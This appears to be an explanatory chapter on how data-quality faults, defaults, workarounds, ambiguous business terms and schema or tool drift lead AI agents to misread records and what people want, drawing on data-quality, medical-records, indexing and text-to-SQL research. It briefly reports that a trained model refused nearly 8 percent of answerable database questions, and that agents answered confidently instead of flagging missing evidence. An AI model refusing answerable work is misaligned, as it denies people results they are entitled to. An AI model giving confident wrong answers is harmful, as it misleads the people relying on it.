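Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, treat an information system as a representation of some part of the world. Things in the world have attributes, and the values of those attributes at one moment make up a state. A customer's state might include an address and an unpaid balance. Some combinations of values are impossible, and the rest are the lawful states. If RW stands for the lawful states of the real world and IS for those of the information system, there are two mappings:

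Rep: RW → IS

Int: IS → RW

Representation (Rep) covers designing the information system (IS) and entering data. Interpretation (Int) covers reading the data to work out the state of the real world (RW). The representation is proper if every state in RW has at least one matching state in IS, and no two states in RW share the same state in IS. A reader can then always work out the right real-world state from the data.

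A design is incomplete if it can't represent some real state. Wand and Wang's example is a customer system that can't accept an address outside the United States. A design is ambiguous if several real states produce the same entry, as when a single phone number field doesn't show whether the number is for the office or home. A system can also permit meaningless states, which match nothing in the world and do no harm unless someone enters one by mistake.

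Garbling happens while people use the system, when someone types the wrong value or fails to record a change, so the entry doesn't match the real state. A reader may notice the error if the entry is meaningless. But if it describes a possible state, the reader will infer something false about the world and can't detect the mistake from the entry alone.

The contact form was incomplete because it had no option for "prefers email", which made "phone" ambiguous. Wand and Wang also mention that a missing option can lead people to record a wrong one. Their term "incomplete design" can therefore describe, from the designer's side, the same form that reward inference describes from the reader's side as a "wrong choice set".

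Designers can fix incompleteness and ambiguity by adding states, and they can block meaningless entries with software rules. Garbling into a possible state is harder to prevent. Adding a check digit to customer numbers helps, because most typing errors then produce an invalid number that the software rejects. Preferences have no similar check, since "phone" is a valid entry whatever the customer wants.

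A combined picture can also be wrong even when every part of the system works properly. Wand and Wang describe an investment firm with a separate subsystem for each stock market. If the firm trades in two markets and one trade reaches its subsystem late, each subsystem is in a state its rules allow, but together they give the wrong position for the firm.

### What each fault suggests about a customer

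*Intrinsic data quality dimensions* (Haug, 2024) disputes some of Wand and Wang's assumptions. It uses an analysis of faulty mappings and a case study to identify six deficiencies: inaccuracy, incorrectness, meaninglessness, incompleteness, absence and redundancy.

Treating redundancy as a shortfall clearly departs from Wand and Wang, who allow several entries to stand for one real state and regard any resulting confusion as the reader's problem, not a design fault. Their view is hard to accept if the reader is an agent that counts records as evidence. Absence presumably means that nobody entered a value the system could have held. Wand and Wang's notion of completeness doesn't cover this, because it concerns what a system can represent.

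The garden centre that orders once each March can show how these faults turn into false conclusions about wants. The details are again invented.

| Real state | Recorded state | Fault | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants deliveries to pause until March | "Inactive", because the menu offers only "active" and "inactive" | Incomplete | It has finished with the company |
| The owner wants calls at the shop, never at home | One phone number with no label | Ambiguous | The owner welcomes calls on that number |
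| It last ordered in March | Last order on 1 January 1900 | Meaningless | It lost interest long ago |
| It asked to stop the printed catalogue | A tick beside "no contact" | Garbled | It doesn't want a call about its spring order |
| It would like email offers, but nobody asked | An empty field | Absent | It doesn't want email offers |
| It complained once about a late delivery | Three tickets for one complaint | Redundant | Punctual delivery matters to it above all else |

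Anyone who looked at the order from 1900 would see that the date was wrong, but a rule that selects every account without an order in the past 12 months would include that customer's account.

Wand and Wang's theory also assumes that a system's designers captured its users' view of the world, which isn't true when the user is a workplace agent. Wand and Wang allow that a user may be a machine, but whoever designed the billing system had an accountant's view in mind, not that of an agent deciding which customers to drop. They also leave out why anyone needs the data, and they assume that the system's requirements "capture the true intentions of the users". They therefore take it as given that the designers got the users' wants right, and they do not cover the customers' wants.

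The theory allows a want to be a state like any other, so a company could record "prefers email" as an attribute of a customer, just as it records an address. But Wand and Wang define a deficiency as a mismatch between what the data imply and what someone would see by observing the world directly. A clerk can check an address by sending a letter to it, but nobody can observe a preference directly. If the company asks the customer, the answer is another record of a choice among the options offered.

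### Fit for whose use

Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked people who use data what quality meant to them. First, 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience listed 179 attributes. Wang and Strong then asked 1,500 business-school alumni to rate the importance of 118 attributes and received 355 usable replies. Respondents rated "accuracy" and "correct" most important. A statistical analysis of which attributes received similar ratings reduced the list to 20 dimensions.

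Twenty dimensions were still too many for practical use, so Wang and Strong had 18 people group them by sorting cards into piles. They dropped five dimensions that people neither placed consistently nor rated highly. Another 12 people then sorted the remaining 15 into four groups that Wang and Strong had defined, and 81 percent of the placements were as expected.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
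| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | Added value, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation |
| Accessibility | Accessibility, access security |

The four groups came partly from Wang and Strong, who had drafted a similar scheme before the survey. The respondents were people who used data to make business decisions in the 1990s. Wang and Strong dropped five dimensions, including traceability, which an agent needs to find out how a record came about.

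The study's most influential idea is that data quality means fitness for use by the people who consume the data. Wang and Strong describe an investment firm whose information managers believed their data were perfect, meaning accurate. The people who used the data disagreed because they couldn't tell where some figures came from, some data arrived too late for their tasks, and nothing showed whether an amount was in dollars, pounds or yen, or in thousands or millions.

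Fitness for use explains why a record that serves one purpose well can mislead when used for another. Suppose the garden centre's billing entry holds its legal name, its accountant's email address and the correct balance. The entry is excellent for invoicing, since every invoice arrives and the garden centre pays it. But an agent that uses the same entry to decide where to send spring offers may wrongly conclude that the customer wants them sent to the accountant's address. The billing staff would never make this mistake because they know whose address it is, which the agent does not.

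In *Data Quality in Context*, Strong, Lee and Wang (1997) examined 42 data-quality projects. They looked beyond the database to the larger system in which people collect data from several sources, store them and use them for decisions. In *Overview and Framework for Data and Information Quality Research*, Madnick, Wang and colleagues (2009) cite this work for the finding that people judge the quality of data differently depending on whether they collect, look after or use the data.

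These differences suggest how a record can be wrong even when everyone is doing their job. A clerk needs to finish the form before the next call, the database team needs every field to hold a valid value, and picking "inactive" for a customer who wants a pause satisfies both. Correcting that one entry would leave the next clerk with the same menu. Madnick and colleagues say that changing the process that produces the data is usually more effective than correcting the values.

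The garden centre has none of the three roles. Whether data are fit for use depends on the user's purpose, and the customers whose wants the data are supposed to reveal usually aren't users. A mailing list that reaches plenty of buyers is fit for the marketing department's use even if half the people on it don't want to be there.

### What the standards grade

ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008) is one of two international standards that turn these ideas into checklists. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. The standard sorts data quality into fifteen characteristics, viewed as either inherent in the data or dependent on the computer system. It covers only structured data, such as database tables, so it excludes most of what an agent reads in an inbox.

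ISO/IEC 5259-2 (ISO, 2024) covers data for analytics and machine learning, including documents, images and audio. It keeps fourteen of the older characteristics, traceability among them, and adds nine, including relevance, representativeness, timeliness and auditability. European standards bodies adopted it in May 2025.

The newer standard is closer to an agent's situation because it measures quality for a particular task. It defines a "data quality subject" as an entity affected by the quality of the data, which would include the garden centre. But none of its 23 characteristics measures whether the data match what that subject wants. The older standard grades "target data", which is data that the organization has decided to analyse. Those data don't include a wish that nobody recorded, so a database can score well without it.

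Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organizations, most of them in car-making or other safety-critical work. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", where lineage means the trail from a piece of data back to its source. Some also treated the material an agent retrieves and the memory it keeps as data whose quality someone has to manage. Only three discussed agent memory in any depth, so this is only an early sign of concern among people who build AI systems.

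### The blood test at four in the morning

The best measurements of how recording routines shape records come from hospitals. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well different sets of predictors indicated whether a patient would be alive three years later. One set described the patient's body, using the test result and whether it was abnormal. Another described the hospital's routine, such as the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the previous test.

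Whether someone had ordered a test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved predictions of survival, and for 118 of those, the timing was a better predictor than the result.

Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4 percent survived three years. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts from tests at 4 pm, at 93.0 percent for low counts and 91.4 percent for high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflected a doctor's worry that may not appear anywhere else in the record.

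Agniel and colleagues therefore object to calling such effects noise. Noise would be random and would tend to average out, whereas doctors order tests for reasons. Other entries are not random either. The date beside a diabetes code shows when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began, and a billing code may reflect reimbursement rules more than the reason for the visit. They also cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses.

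The study's models were kept simple so that the two kinds of predictor could be compared, and the data came from 2005 and 2006. Whether a patient was in a hospital bed or visiting a clinic explained part of the effect of the hour of a test but not all of it, and some test results naturally vary over the day. The models also predicted whether patients survived, not what they wanted. Still, the study shows that the circumstances of a record can be more informative than its content, and the same could be true in an office archive. If a customer who normally writes once a year has sent three short emails since Friday, the dates may be better evidence of urgency than the polite wording. An agent would need to know what is normal for that customer, since a pattern learned from other customers might not apply, just as a model from one hospital might not work in another.

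The amount of data about a person is also informative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. On a standard scale of health, the much sicker patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker patients. Similarly, an agent that learns what customers want from the accounts with the longest histories may learn mostly about customers with problems.

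A gap in the record can also be informative. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* looked at lung cancer patients whose deaths were missing from a health-record database. For 74 percent of them, the last recorded activity fell within four months of their actual death, so inactivity was often a sign that the patient had died. A garden centre's inactivity in October, by contrast, reflects only the season.

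The harm such faults do depends on the question the records are used to answer. In a pneumonia study where they knew the right answers, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, found that a naive reading of the records came close to the truth overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the measured death rate. Similarly, an agent that deletes accounts can be right about most customers and still do serious damage by misreading a few.

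### Defaults, copies and workarounds

Some office forms come with a default value already entered. People who chose that value and people who never noticed it leave the same entry, which makes the record ambiguous in Wand and Wang's terms.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 customers want a weekly newsletter, the box for it starts out ticked, and 80 of the 100 never look at it. If those who look want the newsletter as often as those who don't, six of the remaining 20 keep the tick and 14 remove it. The company now has 86 ticks, and 30 of those customers want the newsletter, so a tick raises the chance that a customer wants it only from 30 percent to about 35. An empty box is excellent evidence that the customer doesn't want the newsletter, because someone had to untick it. If the box had started out empty, every tick would be genuine and an empty box would be weak evidence. An agent that sees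 only the stored values can't tell which form the company used.

Copied text can make one piece of evidence look like many. Suppose a sales assistant starts each order by copying the previous one, including the note "call before delivery". After ten orders there are ten notes, although the customer asked only once. If the original note doubles the odds that the customer still wants a call, all ten together should raise the odds only slightly more, because the copies show only that the assistant didn't delete the line. An agent that treated each note as independent evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1,024.

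Workarounds are what people do when a system has no place for what they need to record. If the sales software has no way to pause an account, staff may set the customer's credit limit to zero, which stops new orders just as well. Everyone in the sales team knows what the zero means. To an agent it looks like a judgement that the customer can't pay, and the agent might start asking a reliable customer for money in advance. No validation rule will catch this, because zero is a lawful credit limit. (Staff may also give an existing field or label a private meaning, which leads to trouble with shared vocabulary.)

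Someone who knows the routine can often undo its effect. An agent could discount the ticks if it knew the form's original settings, and it could read the zero correctly if it knew the team's habit. Agniel and colleagues make the same point about hospital data, where analysts can learn more by modeling the routine explicitly than by trying to remove its effects.

### Wants that nobody wrote down

Some of what people want is never entered in a company's records, as when a customer tells a driver to use the back gate, or a manager says in a corridor that the company shouldn't chase a certain client for payment this year. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide knowledge system, argues that most of what makes organizations effective is unwritten. It finds this knowledge in recorded calls, voice notes, chat threads and "the gap between what the CRM registers and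 what actually happened" (a CRM is software for keeping customer records). The paper relies on older management books for the word "most", which would be very hard to verify by measurement, but anyone who has worked in an office will recognize that there is a lot of such knowledge.

Transcribing every call would capture some of it but reduce people's privacy. It would also change what people say, since the manager in the corridor might not have mentioned the client if a microphone had been running.

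A test from September 2026 gives some idea of how agents cope when nobody has written down which record counts. *Era by Eon* (2026) asked twelve agents questions about a company's data that depended on knowing which record to use. In one question, amounts conflicted, but a property on the customer record named the system that the company relied on, and Claude Fable 5.1 found it in every run. In two others, nothing named the right record. The agents had to notice that one of several projects had stopped changing on a certain day, or that only one proposal had a price guarantee covering the date of signature. The agents gave only one correct answer in 72 runs on those two questions.

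The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. This is consistent with agents opening the record named in the question, finding a plausible value and stopping. Two questions are a small sample, and they concern facts about a company rather than what anyone wanted. The data also contained clues that the agents could have found by comparing dates. If someone only stated a wish aloud, the records may contain no clue, but the agent will still find a plausible value in the field where the answer should be.

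## Shared words with different meanings

Accurate records can still mislead an agent. The garden centre is listed as inactive in the sales software and active in billing. Both entries are correct, and each department understands its own, but a reader who uses both can misinterpret them.

Colleagues may use several words for one thing (synonymy), as when one writes "dormant" and another "lapsed", or one word for several things (polysemy), as with "inactive". Researchers measured both long before language models existed, because early computer users had to type the right name for a command or file to use it.

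### How seldom two people choose the same word

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examined the words that people spontaneously chose for things in five domains. In every domain, two people favoured the same term less than 20 percent of the time. Users who have to guess the one name a designer picked will fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

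The same researchers had described four such data sets at greater length in *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983), a special issue of the Bell System Technical Journal. They treated one person's word as the designer's choice and another person's word as the user's. They then calculated how often the two words would match, and how often two uses of the same word would refer to the same thing.

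| What people named | Who named it | Two people choose the same word for a thing | Two uses of a word mean the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kinds of text correction | 48 secretarial and high-school students | 11% | 15% |
| 50 common objects | 337 university students | 12% | 52% |
| 64 items for sale | 30 homemakers | 14% | 62% |
| 188 recipes | 24 cooks | 18% | 13% |

Even when the same student encountered the same kind of text correction a second time, the chance that they used the same verb was only 34 percent.

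A better name helps, but there is a ceiling. If pᵢ is the share of people who use word i for a thing, two people match with probability

r = Σ pᵢ²

The sum r includes the square of the most popular word's share, so that share can't be larger than √r. For the recipes, r is 0.18, so even the best possible keyword would match at most 42 percent of attempts. Keywords chosen by cooks who taught classes worked no better than those chosen by novices, either for other experts or for anyone else.

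Furnas and colleagues proposed a system with unlimited aliases. It stores every word people use and counts how often they used it for each meaning. When someone types a word, the system shows the few most likely meanings and the user picks one. A short list of aliases is not enough, since 15 names for each common object would have covered only 60 to 80 percent of the words people used. With every word stored and three suggestions shown, the estimated success rate was 58 to 88 percent for common objects but only 26 to 46 percent for recipes.

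A language model provides nearly unlimited aliases for ordinary English without anyone having to compile a list. Its training text describes customers as "dormant", "lapsed" and "inactive" many times. But the original scheme ends with a menu for the user to choose from, while an agent may act on the word without asking. The 1983 account allowed for guesses in help pages but warned that, for commands, "any level of guessing without confirmation may be dangerously out of place".

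### Agreeing on the words in advance

Libraries instead asked people to use agreed words. A controlled vocabulary is a list of terms, each with one defined meaning and pointers from its synonyms. ANSI/NISO Z39.19 in the United States and ISO 25964 internationally describe how to build one.

Editors of a controlled vocabulary choose one preferred term for each concept and cross-reference the other words to it, so a reader who looks up "lapsed" is directed to "inactive". If one word has several meanings, each meaning gets its own term, with a qualifier in brackets. A company could have "inactive (no recent order)" and "inactive (contract ended)". A scope note explains what the term covers, for instance whether a 90-day limit for "recent" runs from the order or the delivery.

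The Medical Subject Headings of the US National Library of Medicine, known as MeSH, are a very large example. They had 27,455 main headings in 2015, according to Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*. An indexer who reads an article on heart attacks gives it the heading "myocardial infarction", and a search for that heading finds the article even if its author never used the term. (In MeSH a "qualifier" is something else again, a subheading such as "abnormalities" that narrows a heading. Specialists in vocabulary have the problem too.)

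Trained indexers with the same list still disagree. Funk and Reid's *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983) compared 760 articles that the library's indexers had processed twice, so the results reflect ordinary work and not a test. There are two usual ways to score such a comparison. If the indexers assign A and B tags and have C in common, then

Hooper's measure = C / (A + B − C)

Rolling's measure = 2C / (A + B)

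A consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. Suppose one indexer assigns 4 tags, another assigns 6, and 3 are the same. Hooper's measure divides the 3 shared tags by the 7 different tags used, which gives 43 percent. Rolling's measure divides twice the number of shared tags by the 10 tags assigned in total, which gives 60 percent.

Funk and Reid's indexers scored 74.7 percent on Hooper's measure for check tags, a short list of required items such as species and sex, but only 48.2 percent for main headings. They agreed more on an article's central topics than on its side topics. Agreement was lower in other databases. *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, by Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues, reports average scores of 32 percent on Hooper's measure and 43 percent on Rolling's for 97 documents indexed twice in a Latin American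 health database. *Indexing Consistency*, by Reich and Biever, compares two organizations that used the same thesaurus but had different policies on what to index and how thoroughly. Their agreement was 24 percent in one sample and 45 percent in another.

Much of this disagreement isn't about meaning. Two indexers can understand a heading the same way but disagree about whether a side topic deserves it, so an agent should conclude little from a missing tag. Most staff who tag support tickets lack an indexer's training, but they choose from shorter menus, and the results for the check tags suggest that a short compulsory list helps people tag consistently.

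Some of the errors, however, are about meaning. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) gives examples from both human and automatic indexing. Of the articles under the heading "Overdiagnosis", 26.8 percent were about a related topic, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. "Papilledema", a swelling of the optic nerve, was the wrong heading for 41 percent of the case reports examined. A wrong tag is worse than a missing one because a searcher who finds it has no reason to look further.

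### Why ambiguity is the harder half

An agent that searches for "dormant" in a company that writes "lapsed" will probably find little, and can try another word. But if it searches for "inactive" and immediately finds a field with that name, it has no reason to search again, even though the company may use the word to mean something else.

The 1983 data show that accounting for synonyms would still leave many errors. Given one guess, a system that knew every word people would use for the recipes, and how often they would use it for each one, would be right at most 28 percent of the time, because many recipes share the same words. The same researchers found that people apply the same word more often to things they judge to be alike, so two groups of customers who have both become inactive may well get the same label.

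But these figures come from single words and short phrases. When people read whole descriptions of the common objects, they guessed the right one about 80 percent of the time. A language model also processes whole sentences, and context removes a lot of ambiguity. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, checked 1,705 articles that software had indexed under *Malus*, the apple genus. In 135 of them, "apple" meant something else, such as a company, a surgical technique or part of a figure of speech. Older software that relied heavily on keywords had indexed most of the articles. A newer program based on machine learning had indexed 82 of them, all correctly. At an error rate of 5 percent, about four of the 82 would have been wrong, so the improvement is probably real, though Wilson wants a larger sample.

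A language model can learn from general text to tell apple trees from Apple computers, because the two turn up in different kinds of sentences. But the two senses of "inactive" turn up in the same sentences about the same customers. They differ because of a setting in the sales software and a habit in the billing department, and a model can't have learned about either from general text.

The best recent evidence on such words comes from text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, reports that models without a company's definitions of "revenue", "active users" and "churn" misread these terms or compute them inconsistently. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that a query based on the wrong business interpretation often still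 runs and returns plausible numbers.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) includes the example of a question about the average daily price of renting a film. A model can calculate each film's daily price and average those, or divide the average price by the average rental period. If one film costs 3 dollars for three days and another costs 4 dollars for one day, the first method gives 2.50 dollars a day and the second gives 1.75. Each answer is right for one reading of the question, so a check for faulty SQL passes both. The person who asked sees only one number and isn't told that the model chose between two readings.

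*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) attributes 44 cases to ambiguous questions. In nine of them, it was unclear which column, value or entity a word meant. "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county, and "points" was the name of two columns in a motor-racing database, one for single races and one for the running total. In another 20, the form of the answer was unclear, such as whether to give a lap time in minutes or in milliseconds. Ambiguity about form is a nuisance but seldom leads to a serious mistake such as deleting the wrong account.

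Synonyms are easy for an agent when they are ordinary words and a failed search is obvious, but they can be hard otherwise. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) also lists column names such as "cust_id" and "client_no", two codes for the same thing, among those that cause models to make mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, describes the same problem with identifiers. Two systems may give one customer different numbers, and a query with the wrong number can run without an error and return nothing. An agent that looks up a customer's number from the sales system in the billing system could find no unpaid invoices and conclude that the customer has paid.

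Ahmed also tested two designs on 21 questions about made-up company data. One agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The other first checked permissions, customer identities and whether the data could support an answer, and it could decline. The first gave eight confidently wrong answers and the second gave none. Both were 90 percent accurate on the questions they both answered, so the gain came from choosing which questions to decline. The test is small, and because the checks covered access rights as well as ambiguity, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking for ambiguity.

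### Two lists called "inactive"

*ABISS* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous and unanswerable database questions, treats two queries as non-equivalent if they give different results in some possible state of the database. The two readings of the sales manager's request, "no order for 90 days" and "contract ended", are non-equivalent because they give different results for the garden centre.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers. The sales software marks 200 as inactive and billing marks 150, with 90 on both lists. Hooper's measure of indexer consistency puts the agreement between the lists at 35 percent (90/260), and Rolling's puts it at 51 percent (180/350). If the manager meant customers whose contracts had ended, which is billing's definition, and the agent used the sales list, it would remove 110 customers who still have a contract and leave 60 whose contracts are over. Both 200 and 150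 are plausible numbers of inactive customers, so the count alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A test might not reveal the difference. If the company tried the agent on a small sample in which the customers who had stopped ordering were exactly the ones whose contracts had ended, both queries would return the same names. The results would differ later, when the garden centre stopped ordering for the winter while still under contract.

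Who is asking gives the agent a good clue to what a word means. *ABISS* includes questions that have a different correct query for each possible user, and a sales manager who writes "inactive" is most likely using the sales software's definition. But that definition may not match what the manager wants. The manager may be looking for customers the company has finished with, and using "inactive" because it is the only label on the screen for them. The contract date could be a better way to find those customers.

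"Customer" and "closed" can also mean different things to different teams. A chain with 12 cafés is one customer to the billing team and 12 to the drivers. The support team closes a complaint when it has replied, while a sales manager may call it closed only when the customer is satisfied. An agent told to send a voucher to every customer with a closed complaint could therefore interpret the instruction in four ways, each of which produces a plausible mailing list.

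### The case against one vocabulary for everyone

The obvious fix is for the company to define "inactive" once and require everyone to use that definition. It has little choice but to do this for some words, such as "revenue", because it can't give its auditors two different revenue figures.

Many other words differ in meaning between departments because the departments do different work. Sales may call a customer "inactive" after 90 days without an order, so that a salesperson knows to phone before the customer leaves. Billing may use the word only when a contract has ended, because it needs to know whom it may still charge. If the company adopts billing's definition, sales will still need its warning list. It may well keep the list under another name or in a spreadsheet, or go on using "inactive" in the old sense in chat. The agent would then find a clear official definition and messages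 that don't follow it, which is arguably worse than two definitions it can see.

The older studies give this argument some support. When the 1983 simulations required every recipe to have its own keyword, the success rate of untrained users fell from 18 percent to 9. Even with carefully chosen keywords, it fell from 31 percent to 11. The two organizations that shared a thesaurus still had different habits. Agreed definitions also need upkeep. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that a policy can change what a metric means without changing the metric's format.

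People can learn an imposed vocabulary if it is small and they use it daily. The 1983 account cites an experiment in which beginners learned a simple text editor about as well with arbitrary command names as with natural ones. A company could reasonably fix the meanings of the dozen words that trigger deletions or payments and leave the rest alone. The agent could read the definitions in a moment, but the people who write the records would have to stick to them.

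Qualified terms, such as "inactive (contract ended)", seem the better choice for "inactive". Sales and billing each keep their own meaning, and the company only has to record that there are two. But people are unlikely to type the qualifier in a chat message, so the agent would still have to work out which meaning a colleague intended.

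## Fields and tools that change meaning over time

Suppose the sales team's written definition of an "inactive" customer is one who hasn't ordered in 90 days, and in June the team shortens the limit to 60. The field keeps its name and its two possible values, but a customer who last ordered 75 days ago changes from active to inactive. Nobody can now tell from the field alone which customers a chat message from May meant by "the inactive accounts."

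A schema is the declared structure of a database or software tool, including its tables, fields, types and arguments (the values a tool takes when an agent calls it). Schema drift occurs when a schema, or the meaning of its fields, changes over time and its users don't account for the change. Vassiliadis (2021), in *Profiles of Schema Evolution in Free Open Source Software Projects*, distinguishes syntactic effects, which make programs crash, from semantic effects, which cause information to be lost or become inconsistent. Without a crash, people may not notice the change.

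| What changes | Invented example | What an old query or call does |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: a field gets a new name or disappears | "last_order" becomes "last_order_date" | Fails with an error |
| Structure: a table splits | Orders older than two years move to an archive table | Runs, but misses the old orders |
| Meaning | "Inactive" goes from 90 days to 60 | Runs, but selects different customers |
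| Behaviour: a default changes | A call with no option used to archive an account and now deletes it | Runs, but does something else |
| Behaviour: a tool becomes stricter | The tool now refuses any deletion without a reason | Fails with an error |

An error helps only if it makes someone stop and look. A nightly script that queries "last_order" after the renaming will crash, and a person will repair it. An agent that gets the same error can read the list of fields and try the most likely replacement. This saves someone a morning's work if the agent picks "last_order_date", but if it picks "last_contact", it will use the wrong date with no error to alert anyone.

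### How often schemas change

*Schema Evolution in Wikipedia* (Curino, Moon and colleagues, 2008) found that the database schema of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, went through 171 versions in four years and seven months. The schema grew from 17 tables to 34 and from 100 columns (fields) to 242. Of the 269 basic changes counted, 104 added a column, 71 dropped one and 43 renamed one.

They also ran 74 query templates from a 2004 release on every later version. Only 22 percent still worked on the last version. The changes had affected at most 32 percent of the schema, but the software used those parts heavily. The test counted a query as working if the database could execute it, even if it returned something different, so the share that still meant the same thing may have been lower than 22 percent.

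MediaWiki is not typical. *Time-Related Patterns Of Schema Evolution* (Vassiliadis and Karakasidis, 2025) covers 151 open-source projects, each with more than a year of history. In two thirds of them, the schema barely changed after it first appeared, or changed almost entirely at one point. A quarter had regular changes, and in 11 percent the changes came late. The data set excludes 132 projects whose schemas never changed, so stable schemas are probably even more common.

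Both studies work from schema files, which don't change when a team redefines "inactive" on a settings page, so neither study counts changes of meaning. A frozen schema may even encourage such changes. If nobody is allowed to add a "paused" status, staff will use an existing field instead, like the sales team that set a credit limit to zero. An agent therefore can't infer stable meanings from a stable schema.

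### Reading a changed database

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoSchema*, tested how well language models cope when a database's structure changes. They started from BIRD, a widely used collection of database questions with reference queries. They kept the questions but changed the schemas in ten ways, by adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging either columns or tables, and revised the reference queries to fit. The table shows how often a model's query returned the same result as the reference query for seven of the conditions.

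| Change to the schema | Code Llama, trained on original schemas | Code Llama, also trained on changed schemas | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Columns split | 41% | 62% | 46% |
| Tables renamed | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Tables added | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Tables split | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 45% | 45% |

Splitting tables hurt the ordinary Code Llama most, and renaming hurt it little. Adding tables caused errors even though the correct query stayed the same, because the model had trained only on schemas that contained the relevant tables and had learned to join every table it saw. Training on changed schemas fixed this. GPT-4's performance barely changed in any of these conditions, so the ranking of harms mostly applies to small models that have learned one layout. All of these models are now old.

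In two further conditions, Zhang and colleagues removed a column or table that the question needed, so the correct response was to report that the information was insufficient. Even a model trained on such cases did this only about 84 percent of the time and wrote a query in the rest. It also became too cautious, refusing nearly 8 percent of the original questions, all of which had answers.

The models in *EvoSchema* could read the new schema, and every renamed column kept its meaning. The test therefore covers only visible changes, which are the easier half of the problem.

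Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested whether the layout of a database affects the answers when the facts stay the same. They stored identical data about an invented social-media service in ten schemas. Four models wrote a query for each of 15 questions in each schema, and the researchers compared each model's results across schemas. Gemini 3's results matched in 81.6 percent of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 67.8, ChatGPT 5's in 43.6 and DeepSeek's in 33.9. On a second data set, about retail, with clearer questions and some newer models, agreement ranged from 47.4 to 88.7 percent.

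All of Claude's disagreements on the social-media data came from queries that ran, because it wrote no invalid ones. When asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude used a table in one schema that listed only streams with clips, so its answer left out streams with none. In another schema, live streams shared a table with other live content, and Claude counted both, which added about 2,000 records. When asked who had hosted the most streams, Gemini named a host with no ID, credited with 2,000 streams.

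These two mistakes look odd enough for someone to notice, but a third doesn't. A query about all creators covered only those who were also streamers, so it returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. A manager who had never counted the creators would find either number believable.

The models in this study saw the schema but not the data, and had to answer with a single query. An office agent can look at a few rows first and would probably catch the host with no ID. A description of the underlying design helped the models, but some disagreement remained.

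### Renamed arguments and extra tools

Tools change as well. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed what a model could read about its tools but not what the tools did. They renamed and reordered arguments, added promotional wording and outdated examples to the descriptions, or placed an extra tool with an overlapping description beside the right one. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and each condition used the same 300 dialogues.

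| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Altered descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed and reordered arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The "before" score varied by one percentage point between runs, so the drop for renamed arguments could be noise. The extra tool caused nearly all of the decline in scores.

Most of the failures were also easy to detect. In the main run with all the changes, the model failed 22 tasks it had previously got right. In 20 of them, a simple checker could reject the model's call, for instance because a required field was missing. Sending the checker's error message back to the model repaired 19 of the 22, while retrying without it helped very little. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only 2.5 points on another set of tasks with heavier changes.

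These results are reassuring about renamed arguments, but largely because the tools' effects stayed the same, so a call in the right form usually did the right thing. The test can't show what happens when the call's form stays the same but its effect changes.

Larger tool redesigns do more harm than renaming. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks with up to 32 equivalent versions of the same tools. Success ranged from zero to 97 percent, depending on the version. Even for GPT-6 Luna, one of the newer models, success varied by 32 points. Merging all the functions of one domain into a single tool lowered success by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools lowered it only slightly. A supplier that merges ten tools into one may therefore cause more trouble than one that renames every argument. Some failures produced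 an error, and in others the agent finished normally with the wrong result.

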